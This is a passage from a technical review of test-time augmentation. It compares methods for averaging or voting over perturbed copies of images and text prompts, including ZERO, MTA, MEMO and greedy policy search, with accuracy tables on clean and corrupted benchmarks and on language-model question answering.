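Shanmugam and colleagues tested these choices on several classifiers and datasets. Their standard set had 30 copies of each image, made from every combination of two orientations (original and mirrored), five crops (the centre and four corners) and three zoom levels (none, 4% and 10%). A larger set had 128 copies, some with changes in brightness or contrast, blur, shearing or cut-outs, which blank out part of the picture. They compared the original prediction with the maximum logit, the average logit and a weighted sum whose weights they learned from labelled images.

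| Classifier and images | Copies | Original only | Maximum | Average | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 30 | 69.4% | 70.3% | 71.0% | 71.1% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 30 | 75.8% | 76.6% | 76.9% | 76.8% |
| MobileNetV2, flowers | 30 | 90.3% | 90.2% | 90.5% | 92.6% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 128 | 69.6% | 66.6% | 70.1% | 70.9% |
| Small network, CIFAR-100 | 128 | 74.4% | 63.9% | 73.4% | 73.2% |

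Taking the maximum did worst with the larger set, lowering the small network's accuracy by more than ten points. Averaging also lowered it, but by less. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the larger set gave a smaller gain than the standard one and required more than four times as much computation.

Crops favour small or off-centre objects, which is one reason over a third of the labels that averaging changed for ResNet-18 ended up wrong. Enlarging a crop makes an object that fits inside it take up more of the picture, but cropping cuts off part of an object that already fills the picture. Averaging can therefore shift the answer from "plate" to "guacamole", or from "piano" to "trombone" when both are in the photograph.

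Zooming causes a different problem, because size can help identify an animal. A leatherback turtle looks more like a terrapin (a much smaller turtle) when enlarged, and a close view of an Egyptian cat's fur was classified as a "tabby". Among the flowers, averaging helped most with roses, since a crop still shows their distinctive petals. It hurt most with bougainvilleas, because some crops left out their distinguishing white stamen.

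Learned weights can reduce such errors. Let z_{m,c} be the logit for class c on copy m. The combined score is either of

$$s_c = \sum_m \theta_m z_{m,c} \qquad\text{or}\qquad s_c = \sum_m \theta_{m,c}\, z_{m,c}$$

The first version has one weight per perturbation. The second has one for each pair of perturbation and class, so a crop can count for more in recognizing roses than bougainvilleas. The second version needs more labelled data. With 30 copies of each image and ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it has 30,000 weights, which had to be learned from only about 25 labelled images per class. Shanmugam and colleagues used held-out images to choose between the versions, and consistently chose the second for flowers and the first for ImageNet.

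They report that their method gains up to 2.5 percentage points. The clearest improvement over plain averaging in the table is 2.1 points, for MobileNetV2 on flowers. On ImageNet with 30 copies, learned weights and plain averaging gave nearly the same accuracy. Greedy policy search, which picks a few useful perturbations instead of weighting them all, did about as well there.

On ImageNet, every copy with a 10% zoom got a learned weight of zero. In the larger set, crops, shifts and blur got high weights, while brightness, contrast, shearing and cut-outs got zero. ResNet-50 needed only 37 of the 128 copies, so a program could skip the rest and save most of the computation. But these weights were learned on ordinary, clean test images, so they could exclude a brightness change that is useless for well-lit photographs but might help with dim ones.

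### ZERO: voting among confident copies

CLIP compares images with class descriptions by turning both into lists of numbers called embeddings. People often use it for classes without labelled examples, which rules out learning how much weight to give each perturbed copy of an image. Methods for CLIP instead use the model's own output to estimate which copies are useful.

*Frustratingly Easy Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Farina, Franchi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called ZERO. It makes 63 random crops of an image, some of them mirrored, and adds the original. CLIP predicts class probabilities for all 64 copies, and ZERO keeps the 30% of predictions with the lowest entropy, which are the most confident. It then sets the softmax temperature, a number that divides the logits before they are converted to probabilities, almost to zero. This gives the top class on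 each copy a probability of 1 and every other class 0, so averaging the results amounts to a majority vote among the confident copies. If there is a tie, ZERO goes through the remaining copies from most to least confident until one breaks it. ZERO doesn't change the model, so it is a form of test-time augmentation despite the word "adaptation" in the paper's title.

ZERO uses voting because cropping makes CLIP overconfident. On ImageNet, Farina and colleagues found that CLIP was slightly more accurate on the crops it classified confidently than on the original images, but its confidence rose much more than its accuracy. ZERO therefore uses confidence to select which copies to include, but ignores it when counting their votes.

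On ImageNet, test-time prompt tuning left the top class of the average prediction unchanged for about 96% of images, so most of the benefit was available from the copies without tuning. ZERO took 0.06 seconds per image and 1.4 gigabytes of memory, compared with 0.57 seconds and 17.7 gigabytes for prompt tuning.

### MTA: finding where the copies cluster

Zanella and Ben Ayed's MeanShift for test-time augmentation (MTA) combines the copies' embeddings instead of their votes. It searches for the point where the embeddings are densest, on the assumption that crops showing the object will lie close together and misleading crops will be scattered.

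Let f_p be the embedding of copy p and m the current estimate of the densest point, which starts at the embedding of the original image. Each copy has a weight y_p, called its inlierness score, and the weights add up to 1. The function K is large when a copy is close to m and small when it is far away. The program alternates between two updates. The first changes the weights:

$$y_p \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{K(f_p-m)+\lambda\sum_q w_{pq}\,y_q}{\lambda_y}\right)$$

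Here w_{pq} is large when copies p and q give similar class probabilities, and λ and λ_y are fixed settings. A copy therefore gains weight by lying near m or by agreeing with other copies that already have high weights. The second update moves m towards the copies that are both close and highly weighted:

$$m \leftarrow \frac{\sum_p y_p\,K(f_p-m)\,f_p}{\sum_p y_p\,K(f_p-m)}$$

When m stops moving, MTA picks the class whose text embedding is most similar to m. MTA uses only the embeddings CLIP has already produced, so it also works with a model that users can reach only through an online service, if that service returns embeddings.

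The copies can raise or lower accuracy depending on how they are weighted. Averaged over 15 datasets, CLIP scored 62.1% without copies. Searching for the densest point with equal weights lowered this to 59.9%, keeping only the most confident 10% of copies raised it to 63.3%, and weighting by the inlierness scores raised it to 64.1%. On ImageNet and its variants, accuracy rose by about 2.3 points with 16 copies and about 4.4 with 128, then levelled off.

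The next table compares the methods using the results in their own papers. The ImageNet average covers the standard test images, a newer set collected in the same way, photographs chosen because they fool classifiers (ImageNet-A), artistic renderings, and sketches. The specialized average covers ten datasets on subjects such as aircraft, food, pets, and satellite images (EuroSAT).

| Method | Five ImageNet sets | Ten specialized sets | EuroSAT alone |
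|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without copies | 59.1% | 63.6% | 42.0% |
| Test-time prompt tuning | 62.4% | 64.8% | 42.9% |
| MTA | 63.2% | 64.6% | 38.7% |
| ZERO | 63.7% | 64.2% | 34.3% |

The biggest gains were on ImageNet-A, where ZERO raised accuracy from 47.9% to 59.6% and MTA raised it to 57.4%. The clearest failure was on EuroSAT's satellite images. CLIP's accuracy there was 42.0% on the original images but only 35.2% on high-confidence crops, so the vote combined worse predictions. On the other nine specialized datasets, ZERO helped most where cropping harmed CLIP's accuracy least.

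### Later tests of the CLIP methods

Independent comparisons have been less favourable. In *The Illusion of Progress?*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) reran many methods under one protocol, using a ResNet-50 version of CLIP. On the specialized datasets, plain CLIP scored 55.8%, prompt tuning 57.8%, MTA 56.8%, and ZERO slightly less than plain CLIP. On the ImageNet sets, all three methods scored between 47.2% and 47.5%, compared with 44.2% for plain CLIP. The protocol used AugMix to make the copies, whereas the original experiments with ZERO and MTA used random crops, which may account for some of the difference. MTA also increased the average gap between CLIP's confidence and its accuracy from 6 to 21 percentage points.

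Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026), in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, measured what each stage of these methods contributes. On ImageNet-A, selecting copies added 18.9 percentage points, the choice of aggregation rule added 2.1, and prompt tuning added nothing measurable. Images where the average prediction was wrong but the prediction for at least one copy was right made up between 49% and 73% of all errors. They used half the copies to identify these images and the other half to test whether confidence distinguishes right copies from wrong ones. The model was more confident on a right copy than on a wrong one only 50.3% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 78.8% over all images.

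On these difficult images, voting among the most confident copies gave the right answer 20.2% of the time, compared with 17.2% for copies chosen at random. A selector with access to the correct label reached 84.0%. This suggests room for better selection, though no real method could come close to that figure, because with so many copies some will be right by luck. A tiny crop of the background can produce a confident prediction. The program already records each crop's size, and favouring larger crops as well as confident ones improved accuracy on 14 of 15 datasets. Sukumar and Thayasiyam tuned this rule on labelled images but left the confidence rule at its published setting, so the comparison somewhat favours the new rule.

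Most of these tests use unusual pictures rather than damaged ones. Huang and colleagues tested both kinds with the same version of CLIP. On four ImageNet variants with unusual pictures, ZERO raised average accuracy from 57.2% to 60.9%, and MTA raised it to 60.8%. On the damaged pictures in ImageNet-C, plain CLIP scored 25.5%, MTA 25.4% and ZERO 23.0%. The best ImageNet-C result, 30.9%, came from BATCLIP, a test-time adaptation method that updates part of the model.

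## Which kinds of image noise does it help with?

Whether test-time augmentation helps depends on the type and severity of the damage and on the classifier. For a conventional network on small images, averaging predictions over perturbed copies reduces errors caused by pixel noise, bad weather and file compression, but adds errors when images are very blurred or have very low contrast. On larger photographs, averaging has often made results on corrupted images worse overall. The results for CLIP differ from both of these patterns.

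### Gains and losses by type

Zhang and colleagues give the most detailed results, because they tested plain averaging as a comparison for MEMO. They used CIFAR-10, which contains 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-10-C, which applies the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C to CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. They classified the images with ResNet-26, a small network, and made the copies with AugMix. In the table, a positive gain is a drop in the error rate, in percentage points.

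| Corruption | Error without copies, severity 5 | Gain from averaging, severity 1 | Gain from averaging, severity 5 | Gain from MEMO, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 48.4% | +5.0 | +5.0 | +4.9 |
| Shot noise | 44.8% | +3.7 | +5.2 | +5.0 |
| Impulse noise | 50.3% | +4.0 | +7.4 | +7.0 |
| Defocus blur | 24.1% | +1.9 | −4.2 | −2.3 |
| Glass blur | 47.7% | +3.8 | +3.0 | +3.3 |
| Motion blur | 24.5% | +1.0 | −1.8 | −0.6 |
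| Zoom blur | 24.1% | +0.3 | −2.2 | −0.9 |
| Snow | 24.1% | +2.9 | +2.7 | +3.2 |
| Frost | 33.1% | +2.6 | +4.6 | +4.8 |
| Fog | 28.0% | +2.3 | +4.7 | +5.2 |
| Brightness | 14.1% | +2.0 | +2.0 | +2.2 |
| Contrast | 29.7% | +1.9 | −3.2 | +1.4 |
| Elastic distortion | 25.6% | +1.7 | +3.9 | +4.5 |
| Pixelation | 43.7% | +2.8 | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| JPEG compression | 28.3% | +3.9 | +6.6 | +6.6 |

Averaging also lowered the error on clean images, from 9.2% to 7.3%, so a gain of about 1.9 points on corrupted images is not evidence of noise resistance. The gains for changed brightness are no larger than that. Over all corruptions and severities, the error fell from 22.5% to 19.9%, a drop 0.7 points larger than on clean images. However, averaging removed a smaller share of the original errors on corrupted images (12%) than on clean ones (21%).

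The benefit of averaging depends as much on the severity of the corruption as on its type. At the lightest setting, averaging helped with all 15 corruptions. For defocus blur, the gain shrank and became a loss as the blur increased: +1.9, +1.2, +0.2, −0.6 and −4.2 points. Differences of less than a point mean little, because the results come from one network and an error rate near 25% on 10,000 images has a standard error of about 0.4 points.

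### Why grain and blur differ

Zhang and colleagues don't explain this pattern, but AugMix's blending of edited versions offers a likely reason, since some of the edits shift or rotate the picture. Suppose a copy is an equal blend of a grainy photograph and the same photograph moved a few pixels to the left. The grain at each point now comes from two different pixels, n₁ and n₂. If their noise is independent with variance σ², the blend has noise variance

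$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\tfrac12 n_1+\tfrac12 n_2\big)=\tfrac14\sigma^2+\tfrac14\sigma^2=\tfrac12\sigma^2$$

Blending two versions of the image halves the variance of the grain before the classifier sees the copy, but it also blurs the copy slightly because the edges of the two versions don't line up. This helps overall when the photograph is grainy, but a photograph that is already out of focus has no grain to reduce, so blending only makes it blurrier.

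The same reasoning fits several other rows. JPEG compression leaves false edges along a grid of small blocks, which blending softens. Glass blur moves neighbouring pixels around at random, so it looks partly like grain, and it is the only blur where averaging still helped at the highest severity. Severe pixelation replaces blocks of pixels with a single colour, and shifting the image cannot restore the lost detail. In a very low-contrast image the edges are already faint, and blending misaligned edges makes them fainter.

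Weather is harder to explain this way, since fog and frost cover large areas that a small shift can't smooth out. Some AugMix edits stretch the range of brightness in an image, which would partly undo fog.

A test by Zhang and colleagues also supports the role of blending. When they replaced AugMix with ordinary crops and flips inside MEMO, error on CIFAR-10-C rose from 19.6% to 20.2%, while error on clean images barely changed (from 7.3% to 7.2%).

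### Greedy policy search

An earlier attempt to get more from test-time augmentation was to learn which perturbations to use. Molchanov, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020), in *Greedy Policy Search*, did this with labelled, undamaged images, in four steps:

1. Draw about 1,000 candidate perturbations at random. Most are short chains of edits, such as a rotation followed by a colour change, each with a fixed strength and combined with a crop and flip.
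2. Run the trained classifier on the labelled images under every candidate and store the predictions.
3. Choose the candidate with the best predictions, then keep adding whichever candidate most improves the average of those chosen so far.
4. Stop at a set number, such as 20, and use the same perturbations for every new image.

The search is fast because step 3 averages stored predictions instead of rerunning the classifier. It is "greedy" because it makes the best next addition each time and never reconsiders earlier choices.

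The definition of "best" turned out to matter. Accuracy was too noisy a guide, since adding one candidate changes the answer on only a few images. The average log-probability of the correct class is smoother, but it penalizes a set of perturbations for making the model overconfident or underconfident, which is easy to fix afterwards by dividing the logits by a temperature τ. Molchanov and colleagues therefore scored each set at its best temperature:

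$$\text{score}=\max_{\tau}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\tau(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Searching with this score brought a WideResNet to 86.4% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a dataset of tiny photographs in 100 classes, compared with 85.7% when searching by accuracy.

The next table gives the results on clean and corrupted images. ResNet-50 used 20 copies of each image and WideResNet used 100. The ImageNet-C column gives mean corruption error and the other columns give ordinary error rates.

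| Copies | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One centre crop | 20.8% | 68.7% | 15.9% | 30.8% |
| Random crops and flips | 19.4% | 70.1% | 14.5% | 28.9% |
| Learned perturbations | 19.1% | 67.3% | 13.6% | 26.6% |

Random crops and flips made ResNet-50 more accurate on clean photographs but less accurate on corrupted ones. This may be partly because the crops cut away too much. ImageNet-C images are already cropped to 224 by 224 pixels, but Molchanov and colleagues used crop settings designed for full-size photographs. Increasing the number of crops and flips from five to ten lowered mean corruption error from 72.3% to 70.8%, which was still worse than using no augmentation.

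Learned perturbations did better than a single crop, but on ImageNet-C they lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error by only 2%, compared with a reduction of about 8% in its errors on clean images. On CIFAR-100-C they removed 13% of WideResNet's errors, close to the 15% they removed on clean images. By the standard that Hendrycks and Dietterich applied to ten-crop evaluation, these results show higher accuracy but not clearly greater robustness.

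A simpler method, which chose edits at random and tuned only their overall strength, had an error of 26.4% on CIFAR-100-C, slightly lower than the 26.6% from the full search.

Molchanov and colleagues were surprised that extreme edits to already damaged images worked better than mild ones. This is probably because the classifiers had been trained on heavily edited images and could still recognize objects in them. For networks trained only with crops and flips, the search selected edits about half as strong and often left the image unedited.

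### MEMO: using the copies to adjust the model

As described earlier, MEMO takes one training step to lower the entropy of the average prediction:

$$H(\bar p)=-\sum_y \bar p(y\mid x)\,\log \bar p(y\mid x)$$

This rewards both confidence and agreement. If a model is certain that one copy shows a cat and certain that another shows a fox, each prediction has an entropy of zero. But their average is split evenly between the two classes and has an entropy of about 0.69, so the training step still pushes the predictions towards each other.

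For networks with batch normalization, MEMO adds a second correction. These networks rescale their internal signals using means and variances recorded during training, which may not suit a foggy or noisy picture. The program replaces each recorded value with a weighted average:

$$\nu=\tfrac{16}{17}\,\nu_{\text{train}}+\tfrac{1}{17}\,\nu_{\text{test}}$$

Here ν_test is the value measured on the test image alone, so this step needs no perturbed copies. The table gives mean corruption error on ImageNet-C for three classifiers. The last is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

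| Classifier | Unchanged | Averaging over copies | Normalization only | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 77.9% | 71.4% | 69.9% |
| ResNet-50 trained on heavily edited images | 53.6% | 55.2% | 51.3% | 49.8% |
| Small robust vision transformer | 49.4% | 53.0% | 48.0% | 40.6% |

Averaging made all three classifiers worse on ImageNet-C. But it helped all three on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renderings, where ResNet-50's error fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. The harm therefore comes from applying these perturbations to corrupted photographs, not from unfamiliar images in general.

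MEMO improved all three classifiers, but using augmented copies accounts for only part of the gain. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the normalization step accounts for 5.3 of the 6.8 points. Adding a training step that reduces the entropy of the prediction on the original image alone brought mean corruption error to 70.4%, and using copies lowered it by only another half a point. For the vision transformer, Zhang and colleagues also trained the model to be confident on each copy separately, without rewarding agreement between copies, and the error was 41.2%, nearly as good as MEMO's 40.6%.

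On CIFAR-10-C, adjusting the model with MEMO helped more than averaging for some kinds of corruption. The two methods did equally well on pixel noise. On severe defocus blur, MEMO did about half as much harm as averaging, and on severe loss of contrast, averaging lost 3.2 points while MEMO gained 1.4. One reason may be that MEMO makes its final prediction on the original image, so any blur the perturbations add doesn't directly affect the answer.

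### CLIP on corrupted images

In *Mint*, Bao, Deng and He (2025) tested ZERO, which takes a vote among confident copies, on three sets of severely corrupted images. ZERO used 64 views of each image (63 AugMix copies and the original) and kept the most confident 10%. They also gave CLIP seven text descriptions of each class, such as "a bad photo of the cat", instead of one, and averaged their embeddings.

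On ImageNet-C, ZERO scored 40.9% and CLIP with one description scored 39.6%, but the gain came from those extra descriptions. CLIP with the seven descriptions and no copies scored 41.6%, so the copies lowered accuracy. The next table shows ZERO's gains over CLIP with seven descriptions for eight of the corruptions.

| Corruption | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | +9.1 | −3.0 | −5.0 |
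| Defocus blur | −2.3 | −3.2 | −1.7 |
| Motion blur | +2.9 | −4.1 | −3.9 |
| Snow | +0.6 | −1.1 | −2.9 |
| Fog | +2.6 | +1.5 | −2.0 |
| Contrast | +13.4 | +14.8 | +10.4 |
| Pixelation | +3.4 | +4.1 | +0.2 |
| JPEG compression | +0.3 | −2.9 | +3.1 |
| Average of all 15 | +3.9 | −0.3 | −0.7 |

Only two results hold across all three columns. Predictions get slightly worse on images with defocus blur, as they did for ResNet-26, and much better on low-contrast images, the opposite of what happened with ResNet-26. The difference on low contrast probably comes from how the methods combine copies. Some AugMix edits restore contrast, and CLIP is likely to be more confident on those copies, so ZERO keeps them and discards the rest. Plain averaging gives every copy the same weight, including those that are still nearly grey.

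Results for pixel noise are the least consistent, with a large gain on CIFAR-10-C and losses on the other two benchmarks. Bao and colleagues used a different size of CLIP for each benchmark, which could account for some of this. But *Panda*, a 2026 paper discussed below, used one size for both CIFAR sets, which have the same corruptions, and found the same split. ZERO raised average accuracy from 59.0% to 63.2% with ten classes and lowered it from 31.8% to 29.5% with a hundred. With a hundred classes, CLIP is wrong on most damaged images even without ZERO, and voting tends to reinforce whatever answer is most common.

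As with MEMO, using the copies to adjust the model helped more than voting over them. Test-time prototype shifting, which uses confident copies to move the class embeddings, beat CLIP with seven descriptions by 5.0 points on CIFAR-10-C and by 1.5 points on each of the other two.

### Corruption that stays in every copy

*Panda* (Deng, Bao and colleagues, 2026) argues that perturbing a corrupted image can't solve the main problem, because every copy still contains the corruption, which biases CLIP towards particular classes. If noise makes CLIP more likely to label any image a frog, for example, it will also bias the predictions for the copies, and a vote among them will give the same wrong label.

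To measure this bias, they compared how often each class occurs with the average probability the model gives it, and added up the differences. Suppose ten classes are equally common, but the model gives "frog" an average probability of 30% and divides the rest equally. The differences are 0.2 for "frog" and 0.2 for the other nine classes combined, so the total is 0.4. On CIFAR-10-C, corruption raised this total sharply. AugMix copies often failed to lower it and sometimes raised it further, possibly because keeping only confident copies favours the same classes.

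Their remedy uses copies that destroy the object and keep the corruption. The program takes a batch of 100 test images, cuts each into 49 square patches, shuffles the patches of the whole batch together and assembles ten scrambled pictures. These show no recognizable object but are still noisy or foggy. CLIP computes their average embedding n̄, and the program subtracts a multiple of it from the embedding vᵢ of each test image:

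$$d_i=v_i-\beta\,\bar n$$

CLIP scores a class by taking the dot product of the image embedding and the class's text embedding t_c, so the new score is vᵢ·t_c − β n̄·t_c. The second term gives each class a penalty that is the same for every image in the batch and largest for the classes that the scrambled pictures resemble most.

Deng and colleagues justify the subtraction with a simple model. An image has a class signal with variance 1 plus a corruption signal with variance s², and the classifier is right when the sum has the same sign as the class signal. If the scrambled pictures give an estimate of the corruption signal whose correlation with it is r, then the best choice of β gives an accuracy of

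$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(\frac{1}{s\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right)$$

With s = 1, accuracy is 75% without subtraction (r = 0) and 83% with r = 0.8. In practice the program subtracts the same average from every image in the batch, so it can remove only corruption the images share, such as a general haze, and not the grain in a single photograph.

The table gives their accuracy results. Tent is a test-time adaptation method that updates a model's normalization layers to make its predictions more confident.

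| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 59.0% | 31.8% | 24.5% |
| ZERO | 63.2% | 29.5% | 24.6% |
| CLIP with subtraction | 61.6% | 33.4% | 26.2% |
| ZERO with subtraction | 64.9% | 33.3% | 27.1% |
| Tent | 62.8% | 35.7% | 25.3% |
| Tent with subtraction | 71.1% | 38.4% | 28.2% |

On its own, subtraction beat ZERO on two of the three sets. The paper's direct comparison with copy-based methods shows a much larger advantage, but its figures for *Panda* match those for Tent with subtraction, so they include the benefit of updating the model. Subtraction was also much faster than ZERO. It added one second to the 17 needed for CIFAR-10's test images, while ZERO took almost nine minutes in total.

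However, the method needs a batch of images with similar damage. Scrambling the patches of each image separately worked considerably worse, so the method would help less with a single foggy photograph.

### Adaptation over a stream of images

The strongest results on corrupted images come from methods that learn from many test images in turn. Bao and colleagues found that as corruption gets more severe, CLIP's embeddings of different classes move closer together. Over 76 combinations of type and severity on CIFAR-100-C, including clean images, the spread between classes had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy. They model the spread as

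$$\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2+d_{\text{irr}}+s^2\lVert\delta\rVert^2+s^2 d_{\text{noise}}}$$

where μ is the class signal, d_irr the amount of irrelevant content such as background, s the severity, δ the change that the corruption makes to every image, and d_noise the amount of random noise. If all four quantities other than s contribute 1, the spread falls from 0.50 on clean images to 0.25 at s = 1 and 0.10 at s = 2.

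A method called Mint treats CLIP's own predictions as provisional labels. It keeps a running average of the embeddings in each predicted class and adjusts the normalization layers to push the classes apart. Its accuracy was 71.0% on CIFAR-10-C, 44.1% on CIFAR-100-C and 47.0% on ImageNet-C, between 5 and 10 points above CLIP with seven descriptions. Mint took 67 seconds to process 10,000 images, while ZERO took almost ten minutes.

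Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, adapt CLIP without making any copies of the image. They noticed that when CLIP misclassifies a corrupted image, the correct class often scores almost as high as the wrong one. Making the model more confident in its top answer would push the correct class down. Their method instead raises the scores of all the classes near the top, relative to the strongest classes outside that group. It also makes weaker updates for classes that the model has already predicted often, and lowers their scores directly.

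On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, this method raised CLIP's accuracy from 24.5% to 36.1%, while Mint reached 30.4% with the same version of CLIP. Accuracy rose for every type of corruption, including those where voting reduced it, with gains of 11.9 points for Gaussian noise, 6.9 for defocus blur, 16.8 for contrast and 20.2 for elastic distortion. The method took 46 milliseconds per image, compared with 11 for unadapted CLIP.

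Testing the method's parts separately supports Deng and colleagues' point about bias. Lowering the scores of overpredicted classes, without changing the model's weights, was enough to raise accuracy from 24.5% to 28.1% on ImageNet-C and from 61.1% to 67.1% on CIFAR-10-C. Raising the scores of near-top classes without either safeguard against bias lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10-C to 58.2%.

These test conditions suit adaptation better than many real uses do. Each test was a long run of images with the same corruption at the same severity, so the model could adapt to it. Processing one image at a time still gave 34.7% on ImageNet-C, but the method carried over learning from earlier images. The bias correction also pushes the model towards predicting every class equally often. That works on benchmarks with balanced classes, but it could cause errors for a wildlife camera that photographs mostly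 deer.

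## Does it help language models with typos and rewording?

Voting over the answers to reworded copies of a question makes smaller language models slightly more accurate. Most of the tests started with clean questions, so they provide little evidence about typos. For damaged instructions, correcting the text first has worked about as well as voting or better, although the correction can also change the meaning.

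### Perturbing text

A program can perturb a question by paraphrasing it, by adding character noise (swapping, adding or dropping letters), or by changing its template. A new template keeps the question's words but changes the layout around them, for example by writing "QUESTION-" instead of "Question:" or labelling the options 1, 2, 3 instead of A, B, C.

Adding character noise takes almost no compute, but paraphrasing requires a language model. Kozodoi and colleagues request all the rewordings of a question in a single call. They instruct the model to leave the answer options and any formatting instructions unchanged, since rewording an option could change which answer is correct.

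Splitting the text into different tokens also varies the input, without changing any characters. A model usually reads "probable" as one token, but a program can feed it the two tokens "prob" and "able" instead. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, tried this on OLMo-2 7B, a small open model. The more ways they split a prompt, the more likely at least one run was to solve the problem, and only this method solved some of the programming tasks. It could also hurt results on easy problems. These results count a problem as solved if any run is right, which assumes there is some way to recognize the right answer, such as running the finished program. They don't show that a majority vote would find it.

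### Voting over extracted answers

Voting requires short answers that a program can compare. Kozodoi and colleagues prompt the model to reason in at most 200 words and then put its final answer between markers. The program counts only the marked answers as votes.

One example is an economics question that consists only of the words "Tariffs and quotas" and four ways to finish the sentence. The correct option, C, is that they lower the amount of the product sold domestically, and option D is that they raise it. The model chose D for the original wording, for a version with a colon added, and for one asking which statement describes the effects of tariffs and quotas. It chose C for two rewordings that asked specifically about domestic sales.

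Kozodoi and colleagues report a three-to-two vote for C, but the answers they list give D three votes and C two. Without the answer to the original wording, the vote would be tied. The example shows that a clearer wording can produce the right answer, but not that voting selects it. Self-consistency, which repeats the original wording, gave D with both four and six samples.

Voting doesn't suit summaries and other long answers, since two of them rarely match word for word. Measuring their overall similarity isn't a safe substitute, because it can miss important changes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* that a small change to a prompt can leave most of a response intact while altering a medical condition, a number or the conclusion. They address this by fine-tuning the model so that the meaning of each segment stays stable.

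### Paraphrases, character noise and repeated sampling

Researchers applied test-time augmentation to text classification in 2022 and, in 2023, to factual probing, which tests what facts a model has stored. Kozodoi and colleagues describe the gains in this earlier work as smaller than those for images, and the factual-probing results as mixed.

Their own study is broader. They took 400 questions from each of six benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects; MMMLU, its translation into 14 languages; MMMU, which combines questions with images; Math500, a set of mathematics problems; HLE, the very hard exam mentioned earlier; and IMDB, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative. The main model was Claude 4.5 Haiku, the smallest of the three they tested. For each method and benchmark, they used separate questions to choose between two, four and six copies.

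The table compares each method with a single call, in which the model also reasons before answering. The last column covers runs with four copies and leaves out IMDB, where the answers almost never differed.

| Method | Gain in accuracy (points) | 95% interval | Questions with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 1.79 | 0.88 to 2.71 | 27.4% |
| Character noise | 1.25 | 0.25 to 2.21 | 37.8% |
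| Self-consistency | 0.92 | 0.04 to 1.79 | 22.8% |

Over all 2,400 questions, paraphrasing gave about 43 more correct answers than a single call, character noise about 30 more, and self-consistency about 22 more. The ranking of the three methods is less certain than their advantage over a single call. Paraphrasing's lead of about 21 questions over self-consistency was significant at the 5% level in a test on the averages of the six benchmarks, but character noise and self-consistency did not differ significantly.

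Kozodoi and colleagues also say that paraphrasing beat self-consistency on five of the six benchmarks. However, on MMLU and IMDB, their standard deviations are identical for all three voting methods. As explained earlier, this measure depends only on accuracy, so the methods probably tied on those two benchmarks.

More disagreement between answers did not bring larger gains. On Math500, character noise produced conflicting answers on 38.0% of problems, compared with 8.3% for paraphrases and 7.4% for self-consistency. A reader can usually guess a misspelled word, but a changed symbol in a formula can create a different problem. The noise may therefore have caused disagreement by making some copies harder or impossible to answer correctly, which doesn't help a vote.

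*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) also found that varying the prompt worked better than repeating it. A set of 12 different proof-checking prompts was more accurate and gave more consistent verdicts than 12 runs of the best single prompt. When the model was unsure about a proof, the repeated runs all fell near the decision threshold, so the verdict flipped easily. However, the 12 prompts described different checking strategies, which is a bigger change than rewording one question.

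### Cost and model size

Paraphrasing needs one extra call to write the copies, but Kozodoi and colleagues calculate that it still gained about 1.5 times as much accuracy per extra dollar as self-consistency. The advantage may shrink with a larger budget. On Math500, paraphrasing did best with five copies, while self-consistency kept improving up to ten samples and nearly matched it.

Using a better model to write the paraphrases made little difference. When Haiku answered the questions, average accuracy was 71.5% with its own paraphrases, 71.5% with those of the larger Sonnet and 71.1% with those of Opus, the largest of the three.

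Using a better model to answer the questions mattered much more, as the results on MMMLU show:

| Method | Haiku | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 79.75% | 85.50% | 88.25% |
| Self-consistency | 81.00% | 86.75% | 88.25% |
| Character noise | 81.25% | 86.75% | 87.00% |
| Paraphrases | 82.50% | 87.50% | 88.50% |

With 400 questions, each question is worth 0.25 points. Paraphrasing helped Haiku answer 11 more questions correctly but Opus only one more, and character noise made Opus answer five fewer correctly. A single call to Sonnet scored three points higher than Haiku with paraphrases, so a stronger model is the better choice where it is affordable. All three models belong to one family, and others may behave differently.

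### Perturbing a question and its image

Kozodoi and colleagues used MMMU to compare changes to the text with changes to the picture. They rotated images by up to 3 degrees and changed brightness and contrast by up to 5%. The model answered each copy separately, and they took a vote over the final answers instead of averaging token probabilities, which the next section covers.

| What changed | Accuracy on MMMU |
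|---|---|
| Nothing, single call | 66.08% |
| Nothing, self-consistency | 67.09% |
| Image | 67.59% |
| Question, character noise | 67.84% |
| Question, paraphrase | 68.09% |
| Question or image, chosen at random for each copy | 66.33% |
| Question and image in every copy | 65.08% |

Applying both perturbations at once did worse than making a single call. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that together they add more noise than voting can remove. The loss is only about four questions, so it could be chance. Paraphrasing alone scored three points higher than the combination, which is stronger evidence against using both.

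None of these experiments tests resistance to input noise, because every question and image was clean. The two text perturbations would probably behave differently on questions with typos. Character noise would keep the user's typos in every copy and add new ones. A model asked to paraphrase a misspelled question will often fix the spelling, so some of the benefit would come from correction instead of voting.

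### How much damage do typos and misheard words do?

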